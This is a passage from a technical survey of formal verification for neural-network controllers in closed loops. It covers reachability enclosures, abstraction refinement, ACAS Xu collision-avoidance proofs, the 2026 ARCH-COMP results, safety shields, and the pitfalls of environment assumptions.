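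Rₜ₊₁ contains g(x, w) for every x in Rₜ and every allowed w,

where g is again one step of the closed loop. A network verifier can supply each step. Li and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to compute bounds on every state variable after one step, and then start again from the resulting box.

If none of the enclosures up to step T contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe for T steps. If one does, the loop may still be safe, because the unsafe state may be in the enclosure but outside the true reachable set.

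### How the error grows

In the running example with k = 1, x′ = 0.2x + w. If |x| ≤ 0.1 at the start, |x| never exceeds 0.125. But if the verifier bounds the plant's term 1.2x and the controller's action −x separately, it can conclude from |x| ≤ h only that |x′| ≤ 2.2h + 0.1, which gives bounds of 0.32, 0.80 and 1.87 for the first three steps. The enclosure passes the permitted limit of 1 at the third step because each step multiplies the previous step's excess by 2.2. If the verifier tracks that both terms depend on the same x, the factor falls to 0.2 and the excess never builds up.

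Boxes also lose the relations between state variables. Suppose each step rotates the state of a two-dimensional plant by 45 degrees about the origin. A square rotated by 45 degrees needs a box √2 times as wide to contain it, and the verifier rotates this larger box at the next step. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide.

Splitting the starting set helps only a little here. If the verifier cuts the square into four smaller ones, each box starts at half the width and reaches any given width just two steps later than the original would. A more flexible shape, such as a polytope, works better. A polytope can turn with the state, so a linear plant adds no error.

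For nonlinear plants, many tools use *Taylor models*, which write the current state as a polynomial in the initial state plus a small interval for the remaining error. In the rotation example, the polynomials are linear and return to their original form after eight steps. For a plant with a sine term, the polynomial can replace sin x with x, which is off by less than 0.0002 for |x| ≤ 0.1. This error shrinks with the cube of the width, so halving the initial range cuts it by a factor of eight, which makes splitting far more effective.

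The same calculation must also include the network. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes CROWN-Reach, a tool that encloses the network's output between linear functions of its input and inserts these functions into the Taylor models. The enclosure therefore preserves much of the dependence of the controller's action on the starting state. Another tool, CORA, uses sets with polynomial boundaries for the same purpose.

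### From a fixed horizon to all time

Most reachability proofs, such as those in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), cover only a fixed time span. Such a proof extends to all future time if some enclosure Rₜ, which contains every state reachable at step t, lies inside an earlier enclosure Rₛ. Every state at step t is then in Rₛ, so every state at step t + 1 is in Rₛ₊₁, and so on until the states are in Rₜ, and so in Rₛ again. All later states therefore lie in sets that the verifier has already checked, and the union of those sets is invariant.

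In the running example with k = 1, starting from |x| ≤ 0.5 leads to |x| ≤ 0.2 after one step. This set lies inside the starting set, so one step is enough to prove safety for all time. Starting from |x| ≤ 0.1, the bound on |x| grows slightly at each step, to 0.12, 0.124, 0.1248 and so on, so no set ever fits inside an earlier one. Starting from the larger set |x| ≤ 0.13 solves this problem, because one step leads to |x| ≤ 0.126, which lies inside it.

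### Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement

An *abstraction* is a simpler model that allows every behaviour of the original, and possibly others. If the abstraction is safe, so is the original. A common way to build one is to divide the state space into finitely many cells and draw an arrow from one cell to another if some state in the first can lead to some state in the second. A model checker can search the resulting graph exhaustively. As Manganaris and colleagues explain, the checker either confirms the specification or returns a path that violates it.

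Such a path can be a *spurious counterexample*, one that the original system cannot produce. For example, one arrow may represent runs that enter a cell at its left edge, and the next arrow runs that leave from its right edge, although no single run does both. *Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* (CEGAR) handles such paths as follows.

1. Build a coarse abstraction.
2. Search it for a path to an unsafe state. If there is none, stop, because the original system is safe.
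3. Test whether the original system can follow the path. If it can, stop, because the system is unsafe.
4. Otherwise divide a cell so that the path disappears, and go back to step 2.

For example, the half-trained controller from the section on certificates applies no control where |x| > 0.6. Runs start with |x| ≤ 0.5 and must keep |x| ≤ 1. The first abstract model has one cell for the permitted states and one for the unsafe states. Because x = 1 can lead to 1.3, an arrow connects the permitted cell to the unsafe one, and the search returns a one-step path. But the path is spurious, because every allowed starting state leads to x′ = w.

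Runs visit some states in the permitted cell that never lead out of it, while other states in the cell lead out but are never visited. Refinement should separate these two groups, and cutting the cell at |x| = 0.5 does so because the inner part then has a transition only to itself. The second search finds no path to an unsafe state, which completes the proof. CEGAR has found the same invariant set, |x| ≤ 0.5, that the barrier function gave earlier.

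If there are finitely many states, the refinement procedure must stop, at the latest when every state has its own cell, but over the real numbers it may divide cells forever.

CEGAR changes the model used in the proof, whereas CEGIS changes the controller. Given the spurious path from the example, a CEGIS learner would needlessly retrain a controller that was already safe. Refining the model, however, cannot repair an unsafe controller. A loop can combine both methods by testing each counterexample on the original system, then refining the abstraction if the counterexample is spurious or retraining the controller if it is real.

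### Abstracting the network

The cells above simplify the plant and the controller together, but a verifier can also simplify the network alone. For example, it can replace each ReLU with a pair of bounding lines, then refine that abstraction by branch and bound. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA can automatically refine its approximations of individual units to get a tighter enclosure.

Merging units gives a smaller network. Suppose a and b lie between 0 and 1, and the output is

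ReLU(2a + b) + ReLU(a + 3b).

Neither unit can exceed ReLU(2a + 3b), so twice this single unit is an upper bound on the output. The bound's maximum is 10, so checking the merged network, which has half the units, proves any limit of 10 or more for the original. For a limit of 8, the merged network has a counterexample at a = b = 1, but it is spurious because the original outputs 7 there. Undoing the merge removes it.

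### ACAS Xu: from the network to the aircraft

The collision avoidance system ACAS Xu shows how much analyzing the closed loop adds to a proof about a network. Its designers computed a large table of turn advisories, which researchers later compressed by a factor of 1,000 into the 45 neural networks used as test cases in earlier sections. Each network covers one combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Every second, the system tells the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports "clear of conflict".

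Network verifiers check ten properties of these networks. *UR4NNV* (2024) describes each property as a requirement that the output fall in a given safe region for every input in a given region. The third, for example, requires a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. As earlier sections showed, verifiers can now quickly determine whether a network satisfies such a property, and some of the networks violate one.

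Aircraft could still collide even if all ten properties held. The third property, for example, covers only a single output, so the network may advise a turn too late for the aircraft's speed or reverse it a second later. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call properties of this kind "sanity checks".

### Forward from the first alert

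Julian and Kochenderfer analysed the closed loop of two simpler systems of their own design, modelled on early versions of the ACAS X family. *VerticalCAS* advises the pilot to climb or descend, and *HorizontalCAS* advises turns. They divided the states into cells and used a network verifier to find every advisory a network can give within each cell. The abstraction allows all these advisories at every point of the cell.

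The VerticalCAS analysis used 653,600 cells, 52.5 million verifier queries and 5.5 hours of processor time. It starts 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation and assumes that the intruder flies level. At every step it also adds the cells at the upper and lower edges of the region, since an intruder may appear there later. When horizontal separation is lost, every reachable state has a vertical separation of at least 390 ft, above the 100 ft that defines a near mid-air collision. The reachable set stops changing 29 seconds later, which extends the proof to all time.

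That result assumes fixed accelerations. If the pilot may deviate by up to 5 ft/s² in either direction, the guaranteed vertical separation when horizontal separation is lost falls to 101 ft, just enough for the proof to hold. At 6 ft/s² it falls to 12 ft and the proof fails. Julian and Kochenderfer note that the abstraction may be the cause, so the failed proof does not show that the real system is unsafe.

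Analyzing HorizontalCAS took 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, even with both speeds fixed. With exact turn rates, the analysis guarantees a separation of 1,046 ft, and the reachable set settles after 115 seconds. When the turn rates can vary slightly, the reachable set includes a collision. Using smaller cells, as CEGAR would, might have removed that collision. Julian and Kochenderfer instead lowered the penalty for alerts in the original table and trained new networks, which are provably safe for turn-rate deviations of up to 0.2 degrees per second but give more alerts.

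VerticalCAS also needed a change to its controller when the pilot could respond up to three seconds late. The network kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following older advice, and the reachable set contained many collisions. Blocking a second reversal removed all the collisions. Position errors of 5% made the HorizontalCAS queries about a hundred times slower, and the proof failed.

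### Backward from the collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied the original ACAS Xu networks over their full range of speeds and angles. They made the aircraft's task easy by assuming that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory immediately.

The method works backward in time from the unsafe states, where the aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and have lost vertical separation.

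1. Divide the unsafe states into small sets, and choose a last advisory for each.
2. Compute all states one second earlier that lead into the set under this advisory. For a fixed turn rate the motion is linear, so a polytope describes these states exactly.
3. Round the earlier states to a grid, run the networks on the grid points, and keep only the parts where a network really gives the chosen advisory.
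4. Repeat until no states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, where encounters begin.

If the procedure reaches the start of an encounter, it has found a collision course for a controller that rounds its inputs. Bak and Tran then replay that course with the original controller. If that run is safe, they halve one of the grid spacings and try again.

With a coarse grid and about 1.27 million sets to check, the search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft flies slowly and turns as soon as the intruder comes into range, but it cannot get out of the way in time. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the network steers it back, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

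Random simulation finds few collisions. With the time to loss of vertical separation counting down, an average of 0.07 collisions occurred per 1.5 million simulated encounters. The fastest aircraft to collide in 150 million of these encounters was flying at 343 ft/s, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 ft/s.

Most of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. The search then covered 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no collision course. This proves safety only for the controller that rounds its inputs. Rounding is not an abstraction in the sense above, because it replaces the network's behaviour at most states instead of adding to it. An aircraft could use the rounded controller, and the proof would then apply to it under the same assumptions.

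The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,200 ft/s, cross the 1,000 ft wide unsafe circle in about 0.4 seconds, so a collision can happen between two checks. Bak and Tran say that standard methods for enlarging the sets could close this gap.

To compare with HorizontalCAS, they fixed the speeds at the same values and completed a proof for the larger ACAS Xu networks in 60.6 seconds. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, this is at most about 2.2 processor-hours, compared with 227 for the cell method. But Julian and Kochenderfer's proof covers the network itself, without rounding.

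### The 2026 competition for closed loops

ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of verification tools, has a category for neural network controllers. In 2026, it tested four tools on 12 benchmarks, using the same hardware. Eleven of the benchmarks run in continuous time, where the enclosure also has to cover the states between the controller's updates. The table shows the results of three tools on these 11, with the running time where a tool proved the specification and a dash where it reported neither a proof nor a violation.

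| Task | State variables | Time span | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 1 s | – | 67 s | 825 s |
| Cart with a rotating arm, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 s | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | – |
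| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 10 s | 227 s, smaller starting set | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | – | – | – |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | – |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | violated | violated | violated |

The quadrotor result stands out because the certificate methods of the previous section had no proof for a quadrotor with 12 state variables, but the two tasks differ. The competition task is only to verify that the craft reaches a given height and holds it until five seconds have passed, and six of the 12 variables start at zero. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 1,024 parts, and JuliaReach succeeded only when the range of each remaining variable was a hundred times narrower.

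The number of controller updates explains the difficulty better than the number of state variables. The cart and pole has only four variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so it makes 500 updates in ten seconds, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. CORA proved the property only for a smaller starting set, with each variable's range cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

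Nobody has solved the docking task. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the task's curved speed limit, which depends on the distance to the target. The speed limit is probably not the whole explanation, because CORA's enclosure "explodes over time" while the simulated runs appear stable. JuliaReach proved the property for half the range of starting velocities.

A controller's training can affect verification more than the choice of tool. In the navigation task, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. Training the controller on sets of states instead of single points cut CORA's verification time from 412 seconds to 2.3 seconds, and JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller.

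All three tools found violations for the airplane and a second double-pendulum controller. Simulations in continuous time are approximate, so CORA and JuliaReach compute guaranteed bounds around the failing run before they report it.

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller acts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. It was often the fastest, with 0.12 seconds for cruise control, but it solves a different problem. On the single pendulum this reversed the verdict, as immrax found a violation where the other tools had proved the property. (For attitude control, the report's table lists immrax's result as a violation, while its text describes it as a proof.)

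VerticalCAS, the twelfth benchmark, runs in steps of one second. The aircraft starts about 130 ft above the intruder, is descending, and must keep 100 ft of vertical separation during ten steps. If the pilot always uses the middle of the permitted accelerations, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all prove this property for descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 ft/s and find violations at 25.5 and 28.5 ft/s. Each result takes less than half a second. A violation is not yet a near mid-air collision, because the ten steps end about 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The violations therefore do not contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof.

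The set of solved problems is almost the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach has become several times faster on some of them. All the networks have fewer than a thousand units and at most five hidden layers, so they are far smaller than the largest networks that verifiers can check outside a closed loop.

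## Proving a simpler program or a safety filter instead of the network

A closed loop can be proved safe without proving anything about the network in it. Suppose the motor in the running example x′ = 1.2x + u + w can push by at most 0.2 in either direction and the disturbance stays within 0.1. Runs start with |x| ≤ 0.5 and must keep |x| ≤ 1. The program u = −0.4x gives x′ = 0.8x + w. If |x| ≤ 0.5, then |x′| is at most 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the set |x| ≤ 0.5 is invariant.

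A network of any size can choose the action u if a check is run before the motor applies it. If |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.4, the next state stays within 0.5 for every disturbance, and the motor applies u. Otherwise, the motor applies −0.4x. By induction, the state never leaves |x| ≤ 0.5, whatever the network does. Such a check with a replacement action is called a *safety filter* or *shield*.

At x = 0.4, the action −0.1 passes but the action 0 fails. The action 0 could bring the state as high as 0.58, and from there a steady disturbance of 0.1 can push it past the limit of 1 even with the motor at full power. The filter therefore has to intervene long before the state reaches the limit.

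### A program extracted from the network

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, build such filters automatically in a loop. They start with a trained network, a plant model, and the sets of starting and unsafe states. The user adds a maximum degree for a polynomial invariant and a sketch of the program, here a weighted sum of the state variables with unknown weights.

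1. Choose a starting state that no invariant covers yet, and take the whole starting set as the region around it.
2. Fit the program's weights to the network by random search. The search simulates the program, compares its actions with the network's at the states it visits, and adds a large penalty for unsafe states.
3. Look for a polynomial barrier function E for the starting states in the region, with the extra requirement that E never increases in a step of the closed loop. The invariant is then the set E ≤ 0.
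4. If the solver finds no such E, halve the region and go back to step 2.
5. Otherwise store the program with its invariant. Stop if the stored invariants cover all starting states, and go back to step 1 if they do not.

The final program tests the invariants in order and uses the weights paired with the first one that holds. The counterexample in step 1 is a starting state that has not yet been proved safe, though it may be safe. The loop is sound, but it may halve regions forever.

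One example is an oscillator whose spring stiffens as it stretches. Its position x starts between −2.5 and 2.5 and its velocity y between −2 and 2, and both must stay between −5 and 5. The first program was 0.39x − 1.41y, but its invariant left out the starting state (2.249, 2). Starting from that state, the loop found a second program, 0.88x − 2.34y, and the two invariants together cover every starting state.

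The network can help find a safe simple program, even though the proof does not use the network. Zhu and colleagues tried to train a linear program directly for a pendulum with a tight limit on its control action. Neither reinforcement learning nor random search found a safe one, but a search guided by the network quickly did. A program that resembles the network should also override it less often.

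They tested the method on 15 tasks, with 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. On seven tasks the network never failed and the filter never intervened. On the other eight, the filter prevented every failure. The table shows seven of these eight.

| Task | State variables | Failed runs without filter | Interventions in 5 million steps | Extra running time | Steps to settle, filtered network | Steps to settle, program alone |
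|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44 | 59 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 8.7% | 375 | 644 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 146 | 514 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 39 | 55 |
| Switched oscillator | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

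Even for the switched oscillator, the filter changed fewer than 2% of the actions. The reason for keeping the network is that the program alone took longer to settle than the filtered network on all 15 tasks, up to 3.5 times as long. Zhu and colleagues give no settling times for the unfiltered network, so these figures do not show how much the filter slows it down.

Some interventions are unnecessary, because an action can take the system outside the invariant and still be safe. On the switched oscillator, 74% of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision. In the platoon, all of them were necessary, but the network often chose another unsafe action right after a correction, so the filter had to intervene several times in a row.

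A polynomial of higher degree can describe a larger invariant, which leaves the network more freedom. In a separate test on the pendulum, raising the degree from 4 to 8 cut the number of interventions by about a quarter. For the self-driving car it cut them by only 4%, while the extra running time rose from 7% to 27%. For the platoon, the solver found no invariant of degree 8 within two hours.

If the plant changes, a new filter can also be computed without retraining the network. When Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, a larger network trained on the old pendulum failed in 77 of 1,000 runs. A new filter prevented all 77 failures. Computing it took under ten minutes, compared with at least 25 minutes to train such a network.

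### Filters computed from a specification

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use reactive synthesis to compute a safety filter without any network. The algorithm takes a safety specification and a finite abstraction of the environment, treats the two as a game, and computes the *winning region*, the set of states from which some strategy keeps the system safe whatever the environment does. The standard way to find this region is to start with all safe states and repeatedly delete any state where every action might lead outside the remaining set, until nothing changes.

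The shield then permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the system in the winning region. It is correct for every environment behaviour that the abstraction allows, and the network can choose among the permitted actions to maximise its reward. A shield can be placed before the network to supply a list of safe actions, or after it to replace unsafe ones. Because it doesn't need a trained network, it can also protect the system during training.

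In the running example, the deletion starts with |x| ≤ 1 and leaves |x| ≤ 0.917, then 0.847, then 0.789. These bounds approach 0.5 but never reach it, so the algorithm would run forever here, although it always stops when there are finitely many states. The winning region is |x| ≤ 0.5, the same set that the program u = −0.4x keeps invariant. At x = 0 the shield permits every action the motor can produce, and at x = 0.5 it permits only a full push of −0.2.

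*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) extends shields to real-valued states and actions. The designer writes the safety requirements as formulas, and before deployment a solver checks that in every situation at least one action satisfies them all. Kim and colleagues call a shield that passes this check *proper*. When the network proposes an unsafe action, the shield replaces it with the closest safe one. At x = 0.4 in the running example, the shield would replace the action 0 with −0.08, whereas the program would apply −0.16.

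The requirements may refer to the past. For a robot that navigates by lidar, Kim and colleagues forbid a return to the same region within a set number of steps, to keep it from driving in circles. The check is certain to finish only if the current state and action fully determine the next values that the requirements refer to, so those values cannot be subject to random disturbances. Without a shield, the robot reached its goal in 98.1% of runs and collided in 1.2%. Kim and colleagues report that the shield made the robot safe with little effect on its performance.

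### When no filter exists

If the disturbance in the running example can be as large as 0.25, it is stronger than the motor and the winning region is empty. From x = 0.5, a steady disturbance of 0.25 pushes the state past 1 in three steps, even with the motor pushing back at full strength. A filter for this system would eventually have no safe action to return. Kim and colleagues point out that a robot cannot always fall back on a default action in that situation, so the designer needs to find the problem before deployment.

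The three-step disturbance is also a short explanation of why no filter exists. Rodríguez and colleagues compute similar explanations by writing out the specification for k steps and increasing k until a solver finds winning moves for the environment, so the first explanation they find is the shortest of its kind.

Every explanation proves that no filter can meet the specification. A search for fixed moves can miss some impossible specifications. If the environment may react to the system at every step, each safety specification that no system can meet has a k large enough for the search to detect it. In one example, the environment needs four fixed moves to win but only two if it can observe the system's first move.

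Reactive explanations take much longer to find than fixed moves. Rodríguez and colleagues tested two versions of each of eight industrial specifications. With the faster of their two encodings, the search for fixed moves covered up to 100 steps in less than 14 seconds, plus a few seconds of preparation. The search for reactive explanations took 6 to 89 minutes for ten steps.

The case study is a drone that must avoid dangerous zones in turbulent wind, and the two kinds of explanation point to different faults in the specification. A fixed sequence of gusts shows that the modelled wind is too strong for the drone under any control. In the reactive explanation, the wind pushes the drone off course and, after the drone recovers, pushes it the opposite way into an obstacle. The designer might respond by assuming that the wind never reverses so suddenly, but the resulting filter is safe only if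 that is also true of real wind.

### A proved set of safe actions

A theorem prover can establish a filter's rule for all parameter values at once, so one proof covers every car or train of the same type. The rule describes a *control envelope*, the set of safe actions in each state. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) computes such envelopes automatically from a model in which the designer leaves the safety conditions blank.

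One of their examples is a train at position p with speed v that must stop before a point e. It can accelerate at a rate A or brake at a rate B, and its controller acts at least once every T seconds. Their tool finds that the train can stay safe if e − p > v²/(2B), which is its braking distance, and that it may accelerate only if

e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

The right-hand side is the distance the train covers while accelerating for T seconds, plus the braking distance from its new speed. At 20 m/s, with A = 0.5, B = 1 and T = 1, the train must have more than 200 m left to be safe and more than 230.4 m to accelerate. The tool also has to ensure that some action is always allowed. Here braking is always allowed, so it serves as the fallback.

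The highway study by Prebet and colleagues extends this idea to a car that follows another. Let d be the distance between the positions of the two cars, L the length of a car, v the speed of the controlled car and v₀ that of the car in front. The controlled car can always brake at a rate b, while the car in front may brake at up to B. If the controlled car would still be moving after T seconds, an acceleration a of at least −b is safe if d ≥ L and

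d > L + v²/(2b) − v₀²/(2B) + (1 + a/b)(vT + aT²/2).

The first three terms on the right ensure that the cars do not touch if both brake until they stop. The last term allows for a delay of T seconds before the controlled car begins to brake, and it is zero if the car is already braking at the rate b. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², with L = 5 m and T = 1 s. Braking is then safe if the cars are more than 5 m apart, keeping a constant speed is safe above 25 m, and accelerating at 5 m/s² is safe above 50 m.

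Prebet and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to show that a car which always obeys this rule never collides, however long the trip, provided it starts far enough back to avoid a crash by braking. The main proofs took between 14 and 22 seconds each. The rule can then filter the network's actions while the car drives, or a verifier can check in advance that the network obeys the rule in every state from which braking would still prevent a crash.

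### The neural car controller

The networks supplied with the case study did not match its written specification. They adjusted a target speed instead of the acceleration, so the "brake" action could make a slow car speed up. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained a new network that chooses directly between braking, holding speed and accelerating. They checked it with NCubeV, a verifier that accepts polynomial conditions and can list every region of inputs where a network violates them.

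For two cars, NCubeV returned 14,917 counterexample regions in 3.6 hours. Simulations from states in these regions produced 538 crashes when the simulator's normal driver controlled the front car and 3,593 when the front car braked hard. Braking in time would have prevented all 538 crashes.

The simulator's normal driver rarely brakes hard, so training included very few emergency stops. Prebet and colleagues also suspect that training started from too narrow a range of situations. In a separate test with a hard-braking front car, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, although every run started from a state where braking could still prevent a crash.

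They then trained a second network with two layers of 16 units. At least 80% of its training runs began in states where a crash was avoidable, and a car had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop in each control cycle. The new network had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking car. But the check, which now covered two to five cars, took 1.9 hours and still returned 11,059 regions. Simulations from these regions led to 4,852 crashes with normal drivers and 8,713 with braking ones. Comparing this region count with the earlier one does not measure progress, because both the network and the specification had changed.

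Retraining had included dangerous situations more often, but it still rewarded good average behaviour over sampled runs. Prebet and colleagues did not add the 14,917 regions to the training data, so this was not a counterexample-guided loop. The test runs could also easily miss the remaining errors.

The task was probably harder because the distance at which the car has to brake depends on the squares of both speeds, while a small ReLU network's decision boundary is made of flat pieces. The network can't match the rule exactly, so it has to brake early to be safe everywhere. A network that always brakes would pass the check, but a reward for fast driving discourages extra braking.

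In 181 of the simulations with normal drivers and 40 of those with braking drivers, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, which seemed to contradict the proof. Prebet and colleagues traced these crashes to the simulator, which advances the cars in short steps and approximates their motion in between. With shorter steps, these crashes disappeared, but almost all the crashes that the network had caused remained.

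The same rule worked immediately as a filter when Prebet and colleagues applied two versions of it to the first network. One version replaces an unsafe action with braking, and the other picks the allowed action that the network rates highest. When the car ahead was braking, both versions reduced the crash rate from 99.6% to zero. They also raised the average reward from 5.44 to 16.47, since a car that crashes collects no further reward. The second version was also meant to check whether the traffic matched the model. The simulator differed from the model so often that this check would have switched the filter off in most states, so they relaxed the check.

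### What each approach relies on

All these proofs depend on the plant model. They differ in what else has to be correct and in how they affect the controller's performance.

| Approach | What else has to be correct | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Program extracted from the network | The solver that finds the invariant, and the check and override at run time | 2% to 21% more running time, and unnecessary overrides if the invariant is small |
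| Shield from a specification | The synthesis tool, and the filter at run time | Changes only actions that could make a violation unavoidable |
| Proved envelope used as a filter | The theorem prover, and the filter and fallback at run time | More reward behind a braking car, with no crashes |
| Network checked against the envelope | The theorem prover and the network verifier | None, but both car networks failed the check |

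Only the last approach lets the network run without a filter. It is also the only one that gets harder as the network grows, since a filter needs just one output from the network at each step.

A common objection to filters is that they need a plant model and a safe fallback, which are often missing where learned controllers would be most useful. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, describes the need for explicit physical models and tractable certificates as a fundamental bottleneck of formal filters, and reports a shift towards learned filters. The fallback can be a whole manoeuvre, such as braking a train until it stops. An aircraft in flight instead needs a backup that keeps it flying safely. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs built around a backup controller.

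A safety filter needs a model of the plant and a safe fallback action, but proving the network safe would not remove either requirement. Alshiekh and colleagues note that a learner can avoid unsafe states during exploration only with outside knowledge, and a proof about a network in a closed loop also uses a plant model. A filter may need less detail, because its model can be coarse and omit everything that does not affect safety. If a state has no safe action for the filter to fall back on, no network can be safe there either.

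This reply does not help when nobody can write down even a coarse model, as may happen with a robot hand that handles soft or unfamiliar objects. The fallback is also a practical difficulty, because a safe action may exist in every state without anyone knowing how to compute it. Learned filters avoid both problems but give up the proof. Where a coarse model and a fallback exist, as on the highway, the filter with a proof is currently the stronger option, since in simulation it made safe a network that had failed verification in thousands of regions.

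## What a proof assumes about the environment, sensors and arithmetic

A proof "for all environment behaviours" covers only the behaviours that the model allows. In the running example, x′ = (1.2 − k)x + w, the model limits the disturbance to |w| ≤ 0.1, and k = 0.3 keeps |x| ≤ 1 under that limit. If the real disturbance can reach 0.3, the state x = 1 can lead to x′ = 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to this environment because its assumption about w is false. With k = 1.2 the next state is w, so |x′| is at most 0.3 and the loop stays safe even with the larger disturbance.

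A controller withstands disturbances up to W as long as |1.2 − k| + W ≤ 1. Errors in the plant model have a similar effect. If the true growth factor is 1.25 instead of 1.2, k = 0.3 allows x′ = 1.05, while k = 1.2 keeps |x′| below 0.15. Reporting the largest W for which a proof succeeds is therefore more informative than reporting only that the controller is verified at the expected W. Julian and Kochenderfer's study of VerticalCAS gives this kind of limit for the pilot's deviations.

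### Assumptions that are too strong or too weak

Wider bounds are safer only up to a point. If W is greater than 1, no controller can succeed, as in the earlier example with disturbances of up to 1.5. The designer notices this because every proof fails. An assumption that is too strong is harder to notice because it makes proofs succeed. For example, no number satisfies both assumptions in "if |w| ≤ 0.1 and w ≥ 0.2, then |x′| ≤ 1", so the statement is *vacuously true* for every k, even k = 0.

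Selvaraj and colleagues show how a subtler version of this error can arise in automated driving. In their model, a car at position x with speed v must not pass an obstacle at position c. Each control cycle begins with the environment choosing c. The model discards the run unless

c − x ≥ v²/(2b),

where b is an ordinary braking rate. As noted earlier, some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. A driving program then requests an acceleration, and a safety controller either accepts it or brakes as hard as possible. It accepts if the car could accelerate at the maximum rate A for the whole cycle time T without passing the obstacle:

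c − x ≥ vT + AT²/2.

This test is faulty because it ignores the distance the car needs to stop afterwards. Suppose A = 2 m/s², b = 3 m/s² and T = 1 s, and the car is at rest 1 m from the obstacle. The test accepts any request, including an acceleration of 1.8 m/s². After one second at that acceleration, the car is 0.1 m from the obstacle and moving at 1.8 m/s, but it needs 0.54 m to stop when braking at b.

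KeYmaera X nevertheless proves that the car never passes the obstacle. At the start of the next cycle, the model discards every run in which the obstacle is less than 0.54 m ahead, leaving only those in which the obstacle has jumped out of the way. Selvaraj and colleagues call such an environment "friendly". One remedy is to add a default case that always lets the environment leave the obstacle where it is, so that the controller cannot rely on the jump. A more general remedy is to require an invariant under which the environment can always make certain moves, such as standing still. The invariant "the car can still brake in time" is strong enough for this, but "the car has not passed the obstacle" is too weak. A correct test would add the stopping distance from the new speed, as the rule for trains in the previous section does. It would then require 1.67 m, so the controller would not accelerate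 at 1 m.

The fault in a second model is its assumption that the driving program requests only accelerations that move the car, within one cycle, no farther than its current braking distance. The obstacle is always at least that far away, so the car is safe even if the safety controller never intervenes. The proof succeeds with the same faulty test, but it establishes nothing about the safety controller.

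Two checks catch many errors of this kind with little effort. A solver can search for a run that satisfies all the assumptions, which exposes contradictions like the one above. The designer can also try to prove that an obviously bad controller, such as one with k = 0 or one that never brakes, meets the specification. If the proof succeeds, the model or the specification is wrong.

### Bounds learned from data

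A designer who does not know how large the disturbances are can estimate a bound from measurements. The simplest method for the running example is to record N disturbances and take the largest absolute value as W. If the measurements are independent and future disturbances follow the same distribution, the probability that more than a fraction ε of future disturbances exceed W is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. For N = 1,000 and ε = 0.005, this is about 0.7%, so the designer can be 99.3% confident that at most one disturbance in 200 exceeds the bound.

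If the controller acts ten times a second, a rate of one in 200 can mean a violation every 20 seconds. Showing with 99% confidence that the chance of any violation in an hour is at most 1% takes about 16.6 million independent measurements. The proof that |x| ≤ 1 whenever |w| ≤ W is still exact, but the claim that the real disturbances satisfy |w| ≤ W is now statistical.

A single numerical bound on other drivers' behavior is often too crude, because they react to what the controlled car does. Chen, Dathathri and colleagues (2020), in *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, learn a bound that depends on the state. Their counterexample loop changes the environment model but not the controller.

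1. A falsifier looks for an environment behaviour within the current bound that makes the controller violate its specification.
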